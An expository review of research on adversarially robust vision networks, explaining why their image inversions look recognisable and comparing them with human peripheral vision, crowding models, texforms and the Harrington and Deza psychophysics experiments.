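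Srinivas and colleagues argue that adversarial training produces such a network because of the training photographs, even though the attacker may move in any direction. Sensitivity along the manifold helps a network tell dogs from frogs, so removing it raises the loss on real photographs. Training can remove sensitivity off the manifold without raising that loss, and doing so makes the network less vulnerable to attack. They admit that they have no rigorous proof of this for deep networks.

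They tested it on ResNet-18s (a smaller relative of the ResNet-50) that they trained on CIFAR-10 by several methods and to different degrees of robustness. They estimated the directions of the manifold with an autoencoder, a network that compresses pictures and rebuilds them. Stronger robust training first reduced sensitivity to off-manifold noise, while sensitivity along the manifold stayed about the same. Even stronger training also reduced sensitivity along the manifold, and accuracy fell steeply. They also compared each network's gradients with those of a diffusion model, an image generator that estimates how to make a noisy picture more natural. The similarity rose with robustness, peaked at an intermediate level and then declined. The peak answers the objection that "aligned gradients" merely redescribes the recognisable images. If the account is right, a network with far too much robust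 training should give worse inversions than a moderately robust one.

Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, asked whether the effect needs adversarial training. They used randomized smoothing, which averages a network's scores over many noisy copies of a picture:

$$\hat f_\sigma(x)=\mathbb{E}_{\eta\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2 I)}\bigl[f(x+\eta)\bigr]$$

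Averaging a network's scores over noisy copies of an image gives a guarantee that adversarial training lacks. With $\sigma=0.5$, if the two highest smoothed scores are 0.9 and 0.05, no change with an L2 size below about 0.73 can alter the label. The researchers trained a ResNet-50 on photographs with random noise added, but not on attacked ones. They then altered the starting images over 300 steps to raise the smoothed score of a chosen class, limiting the total change to 40, as Santurkar and colleagues had. The images came to resemble the chosen class, as they do with an adversarially trained network, whereas an ordinary network produced only grainier versions of the starting images. Using an adversarially trained base network made little difference to the quality.

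This result shows that the recognisable images don't come from a peculiarity of training on attacked pictures. *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition* (2022) offers a partial explanation. It starts from the loss of a network trained with Gaussian noise and derives a term that aligns gradients. Conversely, Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, trained classifiers directly to have aligned gradients and found that they became significantly harder to attack.

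The theory does not cover inversions that start from noise. The equation above holds for faint noise around a natural photograph, but a noise seed lies far from any photograph. Srinivas and colleagues say that extending the result to larger noise requires assumptions about how sharply the manifold curves. Engstrom and colleagues obtained recognisable inversions from noise, so the alignment seems to hold further from photographs than the proof covers.

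If a robust network's gradients lay along the manifold, each step would turn one natural picture into another, so the ears in a picture of a dog would be in the right place. Taken strictly, the account therefore predicts more coherence than robust images have. Kaur and colleagues say that their own pictures often lack global coherence. A picture of a solar dish, for example, contained several overlapping dishes. Coherence also varied with the amount of smoothing. With $\sigma=1$ the loop tended to produce a single instance of the class, while with $\sigma=0.25$ it tended to scatter features of the class over the picture.

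Scattered features may have a simpler cause than the scrambling they resemble. Kaur and colleagues maximised a class score, and a second dish may raise the score for "solar dish" further. Feature inversion has a target photograph, which should penalise extra dishes at least somewhat. Inverting the same photographs with networks of different robustness would test whether scattering in inversions also depends on $\sigma$. If it does, part of the jumble reflects incomplete alignment, and stronger robust training should reduce it until the network becomes excessively robust.

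### Reliance on coarse detail

Any picture is a sum of striped patterns, some broad and some fine. A pattern's spatial frequency is the number of cycles that fit across the picture, where a cycle is one light band and one dark band. In a picture 224 pixels wide, a frequency of 3.5 cycles per image means one cycle every 64 pixels, and 56 means one every 4 pixels. Low-pass filtering, or blurring, keeps the broad stripes and weakens the fine ones.

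Several studies have found that robust networks favour low spatial frequencies, the broad stripes in an image. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2022), in *What Do Adversarially trained Neural Networks Focus*, attribute the robustness of adversarially trained networks to their greater attention to low frequencies. Li, Ortega Caro and colleagues (2023), in *Robust deep learning object recognition models rely on low frequency information*, hypothesised that the same preference partly explains the robustness of networks with brain-like representations. *Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum* found that units in robust networks preferred spatial frequencies closer to those of the macaque primary visual cortex (V1), the first cortical stage of visual processing.

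*A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (2019) found that attacks on an ordinary network spread over all frequencies, while attacks on an adversarially trained one shifted towards low frequencies. The paper suggests that this shift might be the whole reason robust networks have meaningful gradients. Some visualisation tools restrict their search to low-frequency changes to get recognisable pictures, and adversarial training may have the same effect. If so, these gradients would be a consequence of the network's reliance on coarse detail, and not a separate explanation for why the images resemble the photographs.

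Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues (2023) found evidence against the idea that a robust network simply ignores fine detail, in *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness*. They asked 14 people and 76 networks to sort grey, low-contrast photographs into 16 categories. They added noise in one narrow band of frequencies at a time and measured how strong it had to be to bring accuracy down to 50%. The bands where weak noise was enough to do this make up the observer's "channel", the frequencies that matter for recognition. They measured the channel's width in octaves, each a doubling of frequency.

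The human channel was 1 octave wide, and people were most sensitive to noise at around 28 to 56 cycles per image. The networks' channels ranged from 2.30 octaves, for a transformer, to 5.98 octaves, for a ResNet-50 trained adversarially with an L2 budget of 1. Subramanian and colleagues compared ResNet-50s that differed only in their training budget, from 0 to 5. More robust networks generally had wider channels, which made them less like the human channel. A channel of nearly six octaves covers most of the range the study tested, so noise in fine detail can still disturb these networks.

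This finding and the earlier ones can both be true. Subramanian and colleagues say that their results agree qualitatively with those of Li and colleagues, since the networks' channels are centred on low frequencies even though they spread widely. They also note that adding noise to a band and removing the band give different results in people. A network might use mostly coarse detail and still make errors when fine noise is added. Their data do count against the idea that a robust network works like a blurring filter, because noise confined to the frequencies that such a filter removes would not impair it.

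Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*, measured how robustness correlates with the frequencies that networks rely on, then changed those frequencies. They began with networks trained both to classify photographs and to match recordings from the human visual cortex. These networks are harder to attack than ordinary ones. Among them, robustness was correlated with reliance on the lowest frequencies, below 3.5 cycles per image (a rank correlation of 0.87), and more strongly with reliance on the human channel (0.98). It fell with reliance on the finest detail (−0.81).

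Shao and colleagues then trained new networks on sets in which 30% or 50% of the photographs kept only one frequency band intact. In the other bands of those photographs, they shifted the stripes at random, which preserves the strength of each frequency but destroys the layout it carries. Networks biased towards the human channel became easier to attack, despite the near-perfect correlation. Networks biased towards low frequencies became only slightly harder to attack, although their reliance on those frequencies had shifted far more than in the brain-matched networks. The preference for coarse detail therefore looks more like a by-product of better representations than the source of their robustness. These networks had no adversarial training, so the same might not hold for the networks used to make the robust images. Another reason for caution is that Bernhard, Moellic and colleagues (2021)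 found, in *Impact of Spatial Frequency Based Constraints on Adversarial Robustness*, that the effect of restricting a network to certain frequencies depends closely on the frequencies present in the data.

Reliance on coarse detail, rather than robustness itself, may explain how the images look. Comparing low-pass filtered photographs with robust images of the same targets would test this, but no one seems to have published that comparison. The four-pixel example suggests what to expect, because the network that averaged pairs of pixels was a low-pass filter. Inverting such a network from a noise seed would produce a blurred dog covered in static, with its ears softened but still in place.

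Neither the blur nor the static matches the texture-like distortions that Harrington and Deza describe. Robust versions of CLIP fit the low-pass filtering explanation even less well, since their inversions can reproduce small text, which a strong blur would erase. A real network isn't a linear filter, so it might lose fine detail in some way that leaves texture behind. But then low-pass filtering alone would not explain the texture.

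### Cleaner internal features

Ilyas and colleagues divide features into ones that a robust network keeps and ones that it drops. Allen-Zhu and Li (2020), in *Feature Purification*, argue instead that adversarial training keeps most of the features that ordinary training found and cleans each one up a little.

They model a picture as a sum of a few patterns drawn from a large dictionary:

$$x = Mz+\xi$$

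Allen-Zhu and Li model a picture as $x = Mz + \xi$, where the columns of $M$ are the patterns, $z$ gives the amount of each one, and $\xi$ is noise. Most entries of $z$ are zero, so a picture might contain 50 patterns out of 10,000. In ordinary training, each step moves a neuron's weights towards whatever correlates with the label on average. The neuron learns to respond strongly to one pattern, but also weakly to nearly all the others, which they call a dense mixture.

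Suppose a neuron's weights include a mixture of 10,000 patterns at right angles to each other, with 0.003 of each. A typical picture contains 50 of these patterns, each with a strength of about 0.14 and a random sign, so their effects through the mixture mostly cancel and change the response by about 0.003. An attacker can add 0.001 of every pattern. This change has an L2 size of 0.1, a tenth of the size of the picture, but it moves the response by $10{,}000\times0.001\times0.003=0.03$, ten times as much. Because the mixture does almost no harm on real pictures, removing it barely lowers the ordinary training loss, but it does lower the adversarial training loss.

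For two-layer networks and data of this kind, Allen-Zhu and Li prove that ordinary training leaves a network open to attack even with unlimited examples, and that adversarial training fixes this. They also looked for the effect in deeper networks trained on CIFAR-10. One ResNet-34 correctly classified more than 80% of clean pictures but none under attack. After adversarial training, it correctly classified more than 65% of clean pictures and more than 42% under attack. Yet for most neurons, the weights before and after adversarial training had a correlation of around 0.8 or more, while the correlation with the random starting weights was at most about 0.2. If the network had replaced brittle features with new ones, the weights should have changed much more.

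Allen-Zhu and Li started the adversarial training from the ordinarily trained weights, which made the two sets of features more likely to stay close. A network trained adversarially from scratch might find different features. Still, the experiment shows that a small change to existing features is enough to gain a good deal of robustness.

*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) supports a similar explanation. It distinguishes robust features, non-robust features that are entangled with robust ones, and non-robust features that are not. The entangled features look meaningless in gradients and attacks, but the paper presents evidence that at least some of them respond to the same patterns in photographs as robust features do. An ordinary network may therefore already have something like an ear detector. The loop can get the right response more easily with a faint mixture of unrelated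 patterns, so it doesn't draw an ear. Once training has made that mixture ineffective, drawing an ear is the easiest way left.

More recent work attributes the unwanted mixing to superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions. The directions for different features then can't all be at right angles, so activating one slightly activates others. Say a feature overlaps by 0.05 with each of 400 others. A photograph that fully activates ten of them adds at most 0.5 to the feature, and the network can learn to filter out anything below 0.6. An attacker who activates all 400 by 0.05 each adds 1.0. Allen-Zhu and Li's dense mixture involves similar arithmetic but has a different cause. Their patterns don't overlap, and the mixture comes from the way gradient descent learns.

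Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested the idea on small networks that compress 100 features into 20 units and then reconstruct them. Such a network stores more features when they are rarer in the data. They trained 30 networks on data of varying density and found that vulnerability generally rose with superposition. Adversarial training lowered superposition, and networks without this training had about twice as much interference between features. The amount of superposition did not fully explain vulnerability, which dropped when features were stored in opposite pairs. The adversarially trained networks were also often more robust than their level of superposition would suggest.

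The evidence from real classifiers is less direct. Gorton and Lewis had no way to change superposition in a ResNet-18, so they compared versions with different amounts of adversarial training. They trained sparse autoencoders, which try to rebuild a network's activity from a few active features at a time, and these did better on more robust networks. They take this as a sign of less superposition and say they know of no other explanation. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, notes that this proxy differs from the one used in the small networks. The comparison of robust networks with macaque V1 also found that the robust networks' representations had fewer effective dimensions, which might alone make their activity easier to rebuild.

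*Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) argues that superposition is the norm in modern networks, citing a ResNet-18 that computes 1,000 class scores from 512 numbers. A ResNet-50 trained on Restricted ImageNet has 2,048 numbers for nine classes, so it doesn't need superposition to represent its classes. But it might still store more than 2,048 features, such as kinds of ears, textures and backgrounds. If it does, and adversarial training reduces the overlap between them without eliminating it, a robust image could contain faint traces of patterns that don't belong in the photograph. These traces would look more like odd textures than misplaced parts.

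### Likeness, blur and jumbling

None of the four accounts predicts local jumbling by itself. The removal of brittle features and the cleaning of internal features predict only that a robust image will be recognisable, because both prevent an image from matching a target through changes people can't see. Neither involves position. Reliance on coarse detail predicts a blurred likeness with traces of the seed. Aligned gradients predict a recognisable picture and, in the strict version, a coherent one. On that account, jumbling could only be a sign that the alignment is incomplete, and the scattered features that Kaur and colleagues got with light smoothing might be read that way.

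These accounts therefore can't explain the full look of the images without an additional explanation, such as the averaging of feature maps. The peripheral hypothesis could, but only if human peripheral vision loses the positions of details as well as their sharpness. If peripheral vision only blurred details, the hypothesis would make the same wrong prediction as reliance on coarse detail.

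## What human peripheral vision discards

Peripheral vision loses information in two ways. Its acuity is lower, so fine detail disappears, much as it does in a blurred photograph. It is also subject to crowding, which makes an object hard to identify when other objects are close to it, even if it would be easy to identify alone. The parts of a crowded object stay visible and don't look blurred, but the viewer can't tell how they fit together. The appearance claim therefore depends mainly on crowding.

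*A summary-statistic representation in peripheral vision explains visual crowding* (Balas, Nakano and Rosenholtz, 2009) shows how crowding differs from blur, using a letter G on either side of a cross. Someone looking at the cross can easily read the G on the left, which stands alone, but not the one on the right, which has a letter on each side. Blur would affect both. The crowded letters still have sharp strokes, but the strokes seem to belong to the wrong letters. *Metamers of the ventral stream* (Freeman and Simoncelli, 2011) quotes Jerome Lettvin, who wrote in 1976 that letters embedded in text seem to have "lost form without losing crispness".

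According to a rule of thumb called Bouma's law, neighbours interfere with an object if they are closer to it than about half its distance from the centre of gaze. A letter 10 degrees from the centre therefore needs about 5 degrees of space on each side. This spacing hardly depends on the letter's size, whereas blurring affects larger letters less. Strasburger thinks the rule needs qualifying and disputes that crowding is mainly peripheral. Levi and Carney (2009), in *Crowding in peripheral vision*, call crowding the main bottleneck for reading and recognising objects in the periphery.

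### The summary-statistic model

Balas and colleagues propose that the visual system describes each patch of the periphery by summary statistics, which are averages and correlations of local measurements with no record of where in the patch each measurement came from. They took their statistics from Javier Portilla and Eero Simoncelli, who had developed them for synthesising textures. Freeman and Simoncelli built a version that covers a whole picture:

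1. Filter the picture. Each filter responds to edges or stripes of one orientation and one width, roughly as cells in V1 do. Four orientations and four widths give 16 maps, which record how strongly each kind of edge occurs at each position.
2. Multiply pairs of maps, position by position. *Demystifying visual awareness* (2020) treats this as the start of the second stage of the model. The product of the upright-edge map and the flat-edge map is high where the two kinds of edge meet, as at a corner. Multiplying a map by a shifted copy of itself picks out long lines and repeating patterns.
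3. Average each product over a pooling region. The regions overlap, and their width grows in proportion to eccentricity. The ratio of width to eccentricity is the scaling, $s$. If $s=0.5$, a region 10 degrees from the centre of gaze is 5 degrees wide.
4. Synthesise a new picture. Start from noise and adjust the pixels by gradient descent until the averages in every region match those of the photograph.

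The last step closely resembles the loop that makes robust images, since both can start from noise and both match averages. The two kinds of picture could therefore look alike partly because they are made in similar ways.

The version of the Portilla-Simoncelli set that Balas and colleagues used has 1,384 numbers per region, in four families. To show what each family contributes, they synthesised a patch of reptile skin with one family missing at a time. Without the statistics of pixel brightness, the contrast was wrong. Without the autocorrelations, which compare the picture with shifted copies of itself, the cells of the skin remained but lost some of their regular spacing. Without the correlations between edges of different positions, orientations and widths, the individual cells fell apart. Without relative phase, which helps to fix which side of an edge is light, some cells had light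 interiors and others had black ones.

A pooling region with only four positions shows how two arrangements can share the same statistics. Suppose it contains the letters L and I, with a gap after each. A vertical filter gives 1 for the stem of either letter, and a horizontal filter gives 1 for the foot of the L. In the third row of the table, the foot of the L is separated from its stem.

| Region | Upright map | Flat map | Average upright | Average flat | Average product |
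|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L, gap, I, gap | 1 0 1 0 | 1 0 0 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| I, gap, L, gap | 1 0 1 0 | 0 0 1 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| I, foot, I, gap | 1 0 1 0 | 0 1 0 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |

LI and IL have the same three averages. They also have the same autocorrelations, because their upright strokes are in the same places and each has only one flat stroke. The model therefore represents that the region contains an L and an I, but not which comes first. It distinguishes both from the third row, where no stem meets a foot and the average product is 0. Averaging products therefore preserves small arrangements, such as a corner, but not larger ones, such as the order of letters.

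The size of the region decides what counts as small. If each region covered only two positions, the average product in the left one would be 0.5 for LI and 0 for IL, and the model would know the order. (The full set of statistics also uses wider filters, which can respond to parts of both letters at once, so it constrains the order more than this example suggests.)

### Evidence from letters and metamers

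Balas and colleagues tested whether these statistics hold the information that people still have under crowding by running the same task in two ways. Three people looked at a small cross while an array of shapes appeared for a quarter of a second, 14 degrees to the right, and then said which of four letters was in the middle of the array. Six other people looked directly at printed pictures, called mongrels, that were synthesised from the statistics of those arrays. They took as long as they liked and sorted the mongrels by the letter they thought the original had contained. Because they weren't relying on peripheral vision, their errors should mostly reflect what the synthesis had lost.

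The task had nine versions, with different targets and surroundings, such as bars, other letters or pictures of objects. The versions that were hard in the periphery tended to be hard with mongrels too. Accuracy with mongrels explained 65% of the variance in peripheral accuracy ($R^2=0.65$), and the agreement between peripheral observers was only slightly higher, at 0.74. Balas and colleagues blurred the arrays slightly before synthesis to imitate low acuity, so the mongrels also include a little of that loss.

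One mongrel that Balas and colleagues made from four upright A's seemed to contain an upside-down A. If the model was right, people should therefore struggle to notice an upside-down A among upright ones in the periphery. In a pilot experiment with eight people, accuracy was 55%, not significantly better than guessing. The model also predicts that a letter on its own should not be crowded, because mongrels of a single letter were easy to read, even though the letter had moved.

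These experiments measured what people could identify, but two displays that are equally hard to read may still look different. Freeman and Simoncelli tested appearance directly by looking for metamers. Four people kept their eyes on the centre of a screen and saw two synthesised versions of the same photograph, each for 200 milliseconds. They then saw one of the two again and said which it was. Raising the scaling enlarges the model's regions, so the model discards more information and the versions differ more. The critical scaling, $s_c$, is the largest scaling at which people can't tell the versions apart.

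Freeman and Simoncelli estimated it by fitting a curve to each person's answers. Wallis and colleagues later used the same curve, which they write as:

$$d'(s)=\begin{cases}\alpha\left(1-\dfrac{s_c^2}{s^2}\right) & s>s_c\\[4pt] 0 & s\le s_c\end{cases}$$

Here $d'$ is a standard measure of how well someone can tell two things apart, and $\alpha$ is the level it approaches as the scaling grows. At twice the critical scaling, $d'$ is three quarters of $\alpha$.

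The critical scaling averaged 0.48, close to the one half in Bouma's law. It also matched the scaling of cells in V2, the next cortical area after V1. In recordings from monkeys, each V2 cell responds to a patch of the visual field about 0.46 times as wide as its eccentricity, compared with 0.21 in V1 and 0.84 in V4, a later area. A simpler model that averages edge strength without multiplying different maps had a critical scaling of 0.26, near the value for V1. Freeman and Simoncelli concluded that the full model's metamers arise in V2.

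*Metamers of the ventral stream* also tested whether observers were just overlooking the differences. Doubling the viewing time, or pointing an arrow at the part of the picture that differed most, generally raised $\alpha$ but did not significantly change $s_c$. This is expected if the information is gone and effort cannot recover it. In another experiment, five people read crowded letters in the periphery about as well as they read synthesised versions viewed directly when the scaling was 0.5. The synthesised letters were easier to read than the peripheral ones at 0.4 and harder at 0.6.

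*Opposing effects of selectivity and invariance in peripheral vision* (2021) provides further support from experiments with patches of texture. Larger patches made it easier for people to tell apart textures with different statistics, but harder to tell apart two samples with the same statistics. A larger patch gives a more reliable average, which helps people distinguish two kinds of texture, but averaging also hides the details particular to each sample.

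### Comparing synthesised pictures with the photograph

The observers in Freeman and Simoncelli's experiment compared synthesised pictures with each other and never saw the original photographs. Wallis and colleagues objected that a poor model could pass such a test. Two patches of random noise with the average brightness and contrast of a street scene are hard to tell apart, but neither looks like the street. Comparing synthesised pictures with the original is a stricter test, because it can reveal what they all lack.

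They therefore ran both comparisons. Eight people saw three pictures in a row, each for 200 milliseconds. Two were identical, and the task was to pick the odd one out, so guessing would be right a third of the time. The pictures came from 20 photographs. Ten were scene-like, with long edges and clearly separate things such as buildings, faces and text. The other ten were texture-like, with large areas of grass, gravel or fur.

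At a scaling near 0.5, everyone could tell the original photographs from the synthesised versions. The critical scaling was 0.36 for texture-like photographs and 0.22 for scene-like ones. For the two most demanding photographs, people still saw the difference easily at 0.25, the lowest scaling at which the software worked reliably. (A single picture at that scaling took about 35 hours to compute, which helps to explain why these studies use so few photographs.)

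If the visual system pools over regions whose size doesn't depend on the picture, the same scaling has to work for every picture, so the single photograph with the lowest critical scaling sets the limit. Wallis and colleagues conclude that the regions would have to be at least as small as the receptive fields of V1. A picture synthesised with regions that small stays very close to the original, so the model would no longer account for much loss of information.

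The stricter comparison explains only part of the difference between the two studies. When Wallis and colleagues compared synthesised pictures with each other, as Freeman and Simoncelli had, they got 0.28 for scene-like photographs and 0.37 for texture-like ones, both well below 0.48. But these estimates are imprecise because people did badly on this comparison even when the regions were very large.

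A second experiment tested the effect of image content more directly. Wallis and colleagues replaced a round patch of a photograph with a texture made from the patch's own statistics, centred 6 degrees from where people were looking. Four people had to say which of two pictures contained the distorted patch. When the patch was in a texture-like part of a photograph, they stayed close to chance even when its radius was nearly 5 degrees and it almost reached the centre of gaze. When it was in a scene-like part, they readily detected all but the smallest patches, with a radius of 2 degrees.

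How visible this kind of distortion is depends more on the content of the image than on its distance from the point of gaze (eccentricity). Readers can test this on a photograph in the paper, in which Wallis and colleagues distorted a street sign reading "China Lane" in the upper left corner and some brickwork in the middle. To someone looking at the centre of the picture, the damage to the sign is obvious, but the damage to the bricks is hard to see, even though it is much closer to the point of gaze.

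This result limits the peripheral hypothesis. In the periphery, people might well miss distortions in a robust image that affect a dog's fur, but they should often notice ones that break up the outline of its head. But the result also makes it less strange to compare human vision with a network that has no centre of gaze, since people can miss scrambled texture near the centre of their gaze too.

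Wallis and colleagues suspect that the model lacks segmentation and grouping, the processes by which people divide a scene into separate things and see which edges belong together. Critical scaling was lower where their photographs had more junctions between edges. The correlation was −0.54 for T-junctions, which often mark one object in front of another. They looked for this relationship only after seeing the results, so it needs a separate test.

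Crowding experiments also point to grouping. Objects well outside the distance given by Bouma's law can change how much nearer ones interfere with the target. Adding more of these distant objects sometimes makes the target easier to identify, an effect called uncrowding. *Beyond Bouma's window* (2019) notes that uncrowding looks qualitatively the same in the fovea and the periphery, so a purely peripheral mechanism can't explain it. *Flexible contextual modulation of naturalistic texture perception in peripheral vision* (2021) stresses that the standard model pools over regions set in advance. Grouping would require regions that adapt to the objects in a scene.

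The model could still explain what people can *do* with peripheral vision, as Wallis and colleagues accept. Its statistics may hold enough information to predict whether someone can name a crowded letter, but too little to reproduce how a scene looks, which is a problem for the claim about appearance.

### Why the comparisons give different answers

Broderick and colleagues looked for the source of the disagreement with two simpler models. Their luminance model averages only brightness over each pooling region. Their energy model also averages the strength of stripes of each orientation and width, but doesn't multiply different maps. The pictures were about 54 degrees wide and 42 degrees high, so they covered much more of the periphery than earlier ones had. Eight people saw a picture twice in quick succession and said which half had changed. The critical scaling depended heavily on both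 the statistics and the comparison:

| Study and statistics | Two synthesised pictures | Synthesised picture and photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Freeman and Simoncelli, texture | 0.48 | not tested |
| Wallis and colleagues, texture, texture-like photographs | 0.37 | 0.36 |
| Wallis and colleagues, texture, scene-like photographs | 0.28 | 0.22 |
| Broderick and colleagues, energy | 0.25 | 0.065 |
| Broderick and colleagues, luminance | no estimate possible | 0.017 |

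Two pictures synthesised with the luminance model were almost impossible to tell apart at any scaling, even when both obviously differed from the photograph, though only one observer, an author of the paper, attempted this comparison. As in the four-pixel example, matching brightness averages leaves the seed's static in place, and different samples of static look much alike.

Broderick and colleagues therefore attribute part of the disagreement to the seeds, the images from which synthesis starts. A model has a huge number of metamers for any photograph, but synthesis that starts from noise reaches only a small, fairly uniform group of them. They tested this by starting from other photographs. With the energy model, the critical scaling for two synthesised pictures fell from 0.25 to 0.11, because traces of the seed photographs, such as power lines or the edges of tiles, made the pictures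 easier to tell apart. When one of the pictures was the original, the choice of seed had almost no effect. The data for photograph seeds come from the same single observer, so the exact values could change with more people.

Robust images also depend on their noise seeds, so two robust images of the same photograph may look alike in the periphery only because their seeds led to similar results. Comparing a robust image with the photograph avoids this problem.

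The estimate of how much information vision discards also depends on which pictures are compared. At the critical scaling for two noise-seeded pictures, the energy model describes a picture using 2.6% as many numbers as the picture has pixels. At the critical scaling for comparisons with the photograph, it uses 34.7%, more than ten times as many. Broderick and colleagues caution that both figures are too high because the overlapping regions make many of the numbers redundant.

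Broderick and colleagues disagree with Wallis and colleagues about the role of content. In their data, the critical scaling varied little from one photograph to another, but how well people did above that scaling varied. People rarely saw the difference between a photograph of a llama, mostly soft and cloud-like, and a synthesised version, even when the pooling regions were very large. They saw it easily for a photograph of New York, which is full of sharp edges. Broderick and colleagues argue that this variation doesn't count against a pooling model, because such a model predicts only when two pictures look identical, not how different they look otherwise. Their experiment did not include texture statistics, so it doesn't settle the matter for those. Either way, the practical lesson for robust images is that people are much more likely to notice lost structure in a picture with sharp outlines.

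Their results also suggest how blur and crowding might be related. At 20 degrees from the centre of gaze, the strict comparisons imply that people average brightness over about 0.3 degrees, the strength of stripes over 1.3 degrees, and texture statistics over 4.4 degrees in scene-like photographs. Averaging brightness over a small region blurs the image, while averaging products of edges over a larger region keeps the parts recognisable but loses their positions, as happens in crowding. Broderick and colleagues favour the view that successive stages of vision repeat the same operation on more complex features and over larger regions.

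### Texforms

Freeman and Simoncelli's synthesised pictures are intact at the centre and more distorted towards the edges, because the model's pooling regions shrink to almost nothing near the gaze point. This makes it hard to see what happens to a whole object. In 2016 Long and colleagues avoided this problem with texforms, which are pictures synthesised from photographs of objects with the simulated gaze point outside the picture, so that the whole object lies in the model's periphery. In 2018 they used texforms of animals and objects in a brain-imaging study.

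In a picture 6 degrees wide with a scaling of 0.5 (numbers chosen for illustration), the regions at the left and right edges are 1.5 degrees wide when the gaze point is at the centre, and those nearer the middle are smaller. If the gaze point moves 10 degrees to the left of the centre and the synthesis is otherwise the same, the regions are 3.5 degrees wide at the left edge and 6.5 degrees at the right edge. A single region can then cover most of an animal, so its averages no longer determine where the legs or ears go.

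*Cortical topographic motifs emerge in a self-organized map of object space* describes texforms, images that keep an object's local texture and coarse form but lose its clear contours and three-dimensional shape. People can't recognise texforms at the basic level (as a "dog" or "chair", for example), whereas robust images stay recognisable. Yet texforms of animals and objects evoke the same large-scale pattern of responses in the visual cortex as recognisable pictures do. Kramer, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Contributions of early and mid-level visual cortex to high-level object categorization*, report that people can still sort texforms into animals and objects, or into big and small things.

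A texform shows what the model discards from an object in its periphery. Whether people discard the same information depends on the scaling. Experiments by Wallis and colleagues suggest that a scaling of 0.5 removes structure people would notice, at least in objects with clear outlines. If a robust image resembles a texform, the network and the model discard similar information, but human peripheral vision may discard less than either.

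## The experiment that compared robust images with peripheral vision

No one can write down what a person's peripheral vision does to a picture, so Harrington and Deza tested it indirectly. If people stop seeing the difference between a photograph and its robust image at some distance from the centre of gaze, then human vision at that distance discards whatever separates the two. Writing $g^{\,r}$ for human processing at eccentricity $r$, $x$ for the photograph and $\tilde x$ for its robust image, they looked for an eccentricity $r_*$ at which

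$$\|g^{\,r_*}(x)-g^{\,r_*}(\tilde x)\|_2=0$$

They also made the stronger prediction that, at every eccentricity, robust images would be as hard for people to tell from photographs as texforms are. Texforms come from a model of peripheral vision, so if the results for the two kinds of image matched, they would connect the robust network to peripheral vision too.

### The pictures and the two tasks

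The photographs came from the test set of Restricted ImageNet, which covers dogs, cats, frogs, turtles, birds, primates, fish, crabs and insects. Harrington and Deza used nearly equal numbers from each class, because people might spot changes to a dog more easily than changes to a fish. Each target had two standard images, two robust images and two texforms, one per noise seed.

A texform depends on two settings, the scaling $s$ of the pooling regions and the position $z$ of the simulated gaze point. Harrington and Deza chose them with DISTS, a measure of how different two pictures look that tolerates changes in the exact arrangement of texture. On 45 photographs, five per class, they looked for settings that made texforms differ from the photographs by the same average amount as robust images do:

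$$(s_*,z_*)=\arg\min_{s,z}\Bigl|\;\mathbb{E}\bigl[Q(x,\tilde x)\bigr]-\mathbb{E}\bigl[Q(x,\hat x_{s,z})\bigr]\Bigr|$$

Here $Q$ is the DISTS score and $\hat x_{s,z}$ is the texform. The search gave a scaling of 0.5 and a gaze point at 640 pixels, well outside the 256-pixel picture. Harrington and Deza then kept these settings fixed, so a texform, like a robust image, is the same picture wherever it appears on the screen. They left out 18 of the 894 texforms because the two seeds had led to identical pictures. All 18 were of dogs or cats.

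Twelve MIT undergraduates with good eyesight took part, without knowing the purpose of the study. They sat 50 cm from a wide screen with their chins on a rest. Each picture was 6.67 degrees wide, a little over three thumbs at arm's length. Everyone did two tasks while looking at the centre of the screen:

- In the oddity task, three pictures appeared one after another in the periphery, each for 100 milliseconds, with half a second between them. The observer said which one was different. Guessing would be right 33.3% of the time.
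- In the matching task, a picture appeared at the centre of gaze for 100 milliseconds. A second later, two candidates appeared for 100 milliseconds, one on each side, and the observer said which matched it. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

Some trials compared a photograph with a synthesised version of it, and others compared two versions synthesised from different seeds. Participants always did the oddity task first, so that they had not looked directly at a picture before judging it in the periphery.

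Each observer did 72 oddity trials and 80 matching trials for every combination of image type, comparison and eccentricity. With that many trials, one person's accuracy near chance is uncertain by about 11 percentage points either way. Pooling all twelve observers reduces this to about 3 points, if they perform alike.

### What the observers could tell apart

The two tasks gave the same pattern:

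| Image type | Against the photograph | Against a version from another seed |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Almost perfect at every eccentricity | Near chance at every eccentricity |
| Robust | Falls towards chance with eccentricity | Falls towards chance with eccentricity |
| Texform | Falls towards chance with eccentricity | Falls towards chance with eccentricity |

Standard images made from noise still look like static. People can easily tell static from a photograph, even in peripheral vision, but have trouble telling it from other static. Broderick and colleagues found the same with their brightness-matched pictures.

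The curves for robust images and texforms were both S-shaped and largely overlapped. Each observer's results showed the same trends, so the overlap was not produced by averaging people who behaved differently. MIT News called this agreement perhaps the most striking result. Wallis, whom Harrington and Deza thank for discussions and suggesting controls, more cautiously described the two declines as "qualitatively similar".

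Harrington and Deza report that robust images become indistinguishable from photographs slightly more than 30 degrees from where a person is looking, or about fifteen thumb-widths at arm's length. Their plots run from 5 to 30 degrees, so they seem to have extrapolated a little past the last measurement. Closer in, people could still see the difference, so over much of the visual field they keep some detail that the robust network discards.

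### Comparing the pictures by computer

Harrington and Deza recognise that many different distortions might produce the same accuracy in such tasks. To narrow the possibilities, they compared the pictures using two measures, DISTS and mean squared error (the average squared difference between corresponding pixels). They did this at full resolution to approximate the fovea, and again after blurring and halving the pictures three times to approximate the periphery.

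A row of fine stripes with brightnesses (0, 10, 0, 10) shows how the measures can give different results. Shifting the row by one pixel gives (10, 0, 10, 0), which looks like the same texture but has a mean squared error of 100 from the original. An even grey, (5, 5, 5, 5), has an error of only 25, although the stripes are gone. Blurring that averages neighbouring pixels turns all three rows into the same grey, so both errors become zero.

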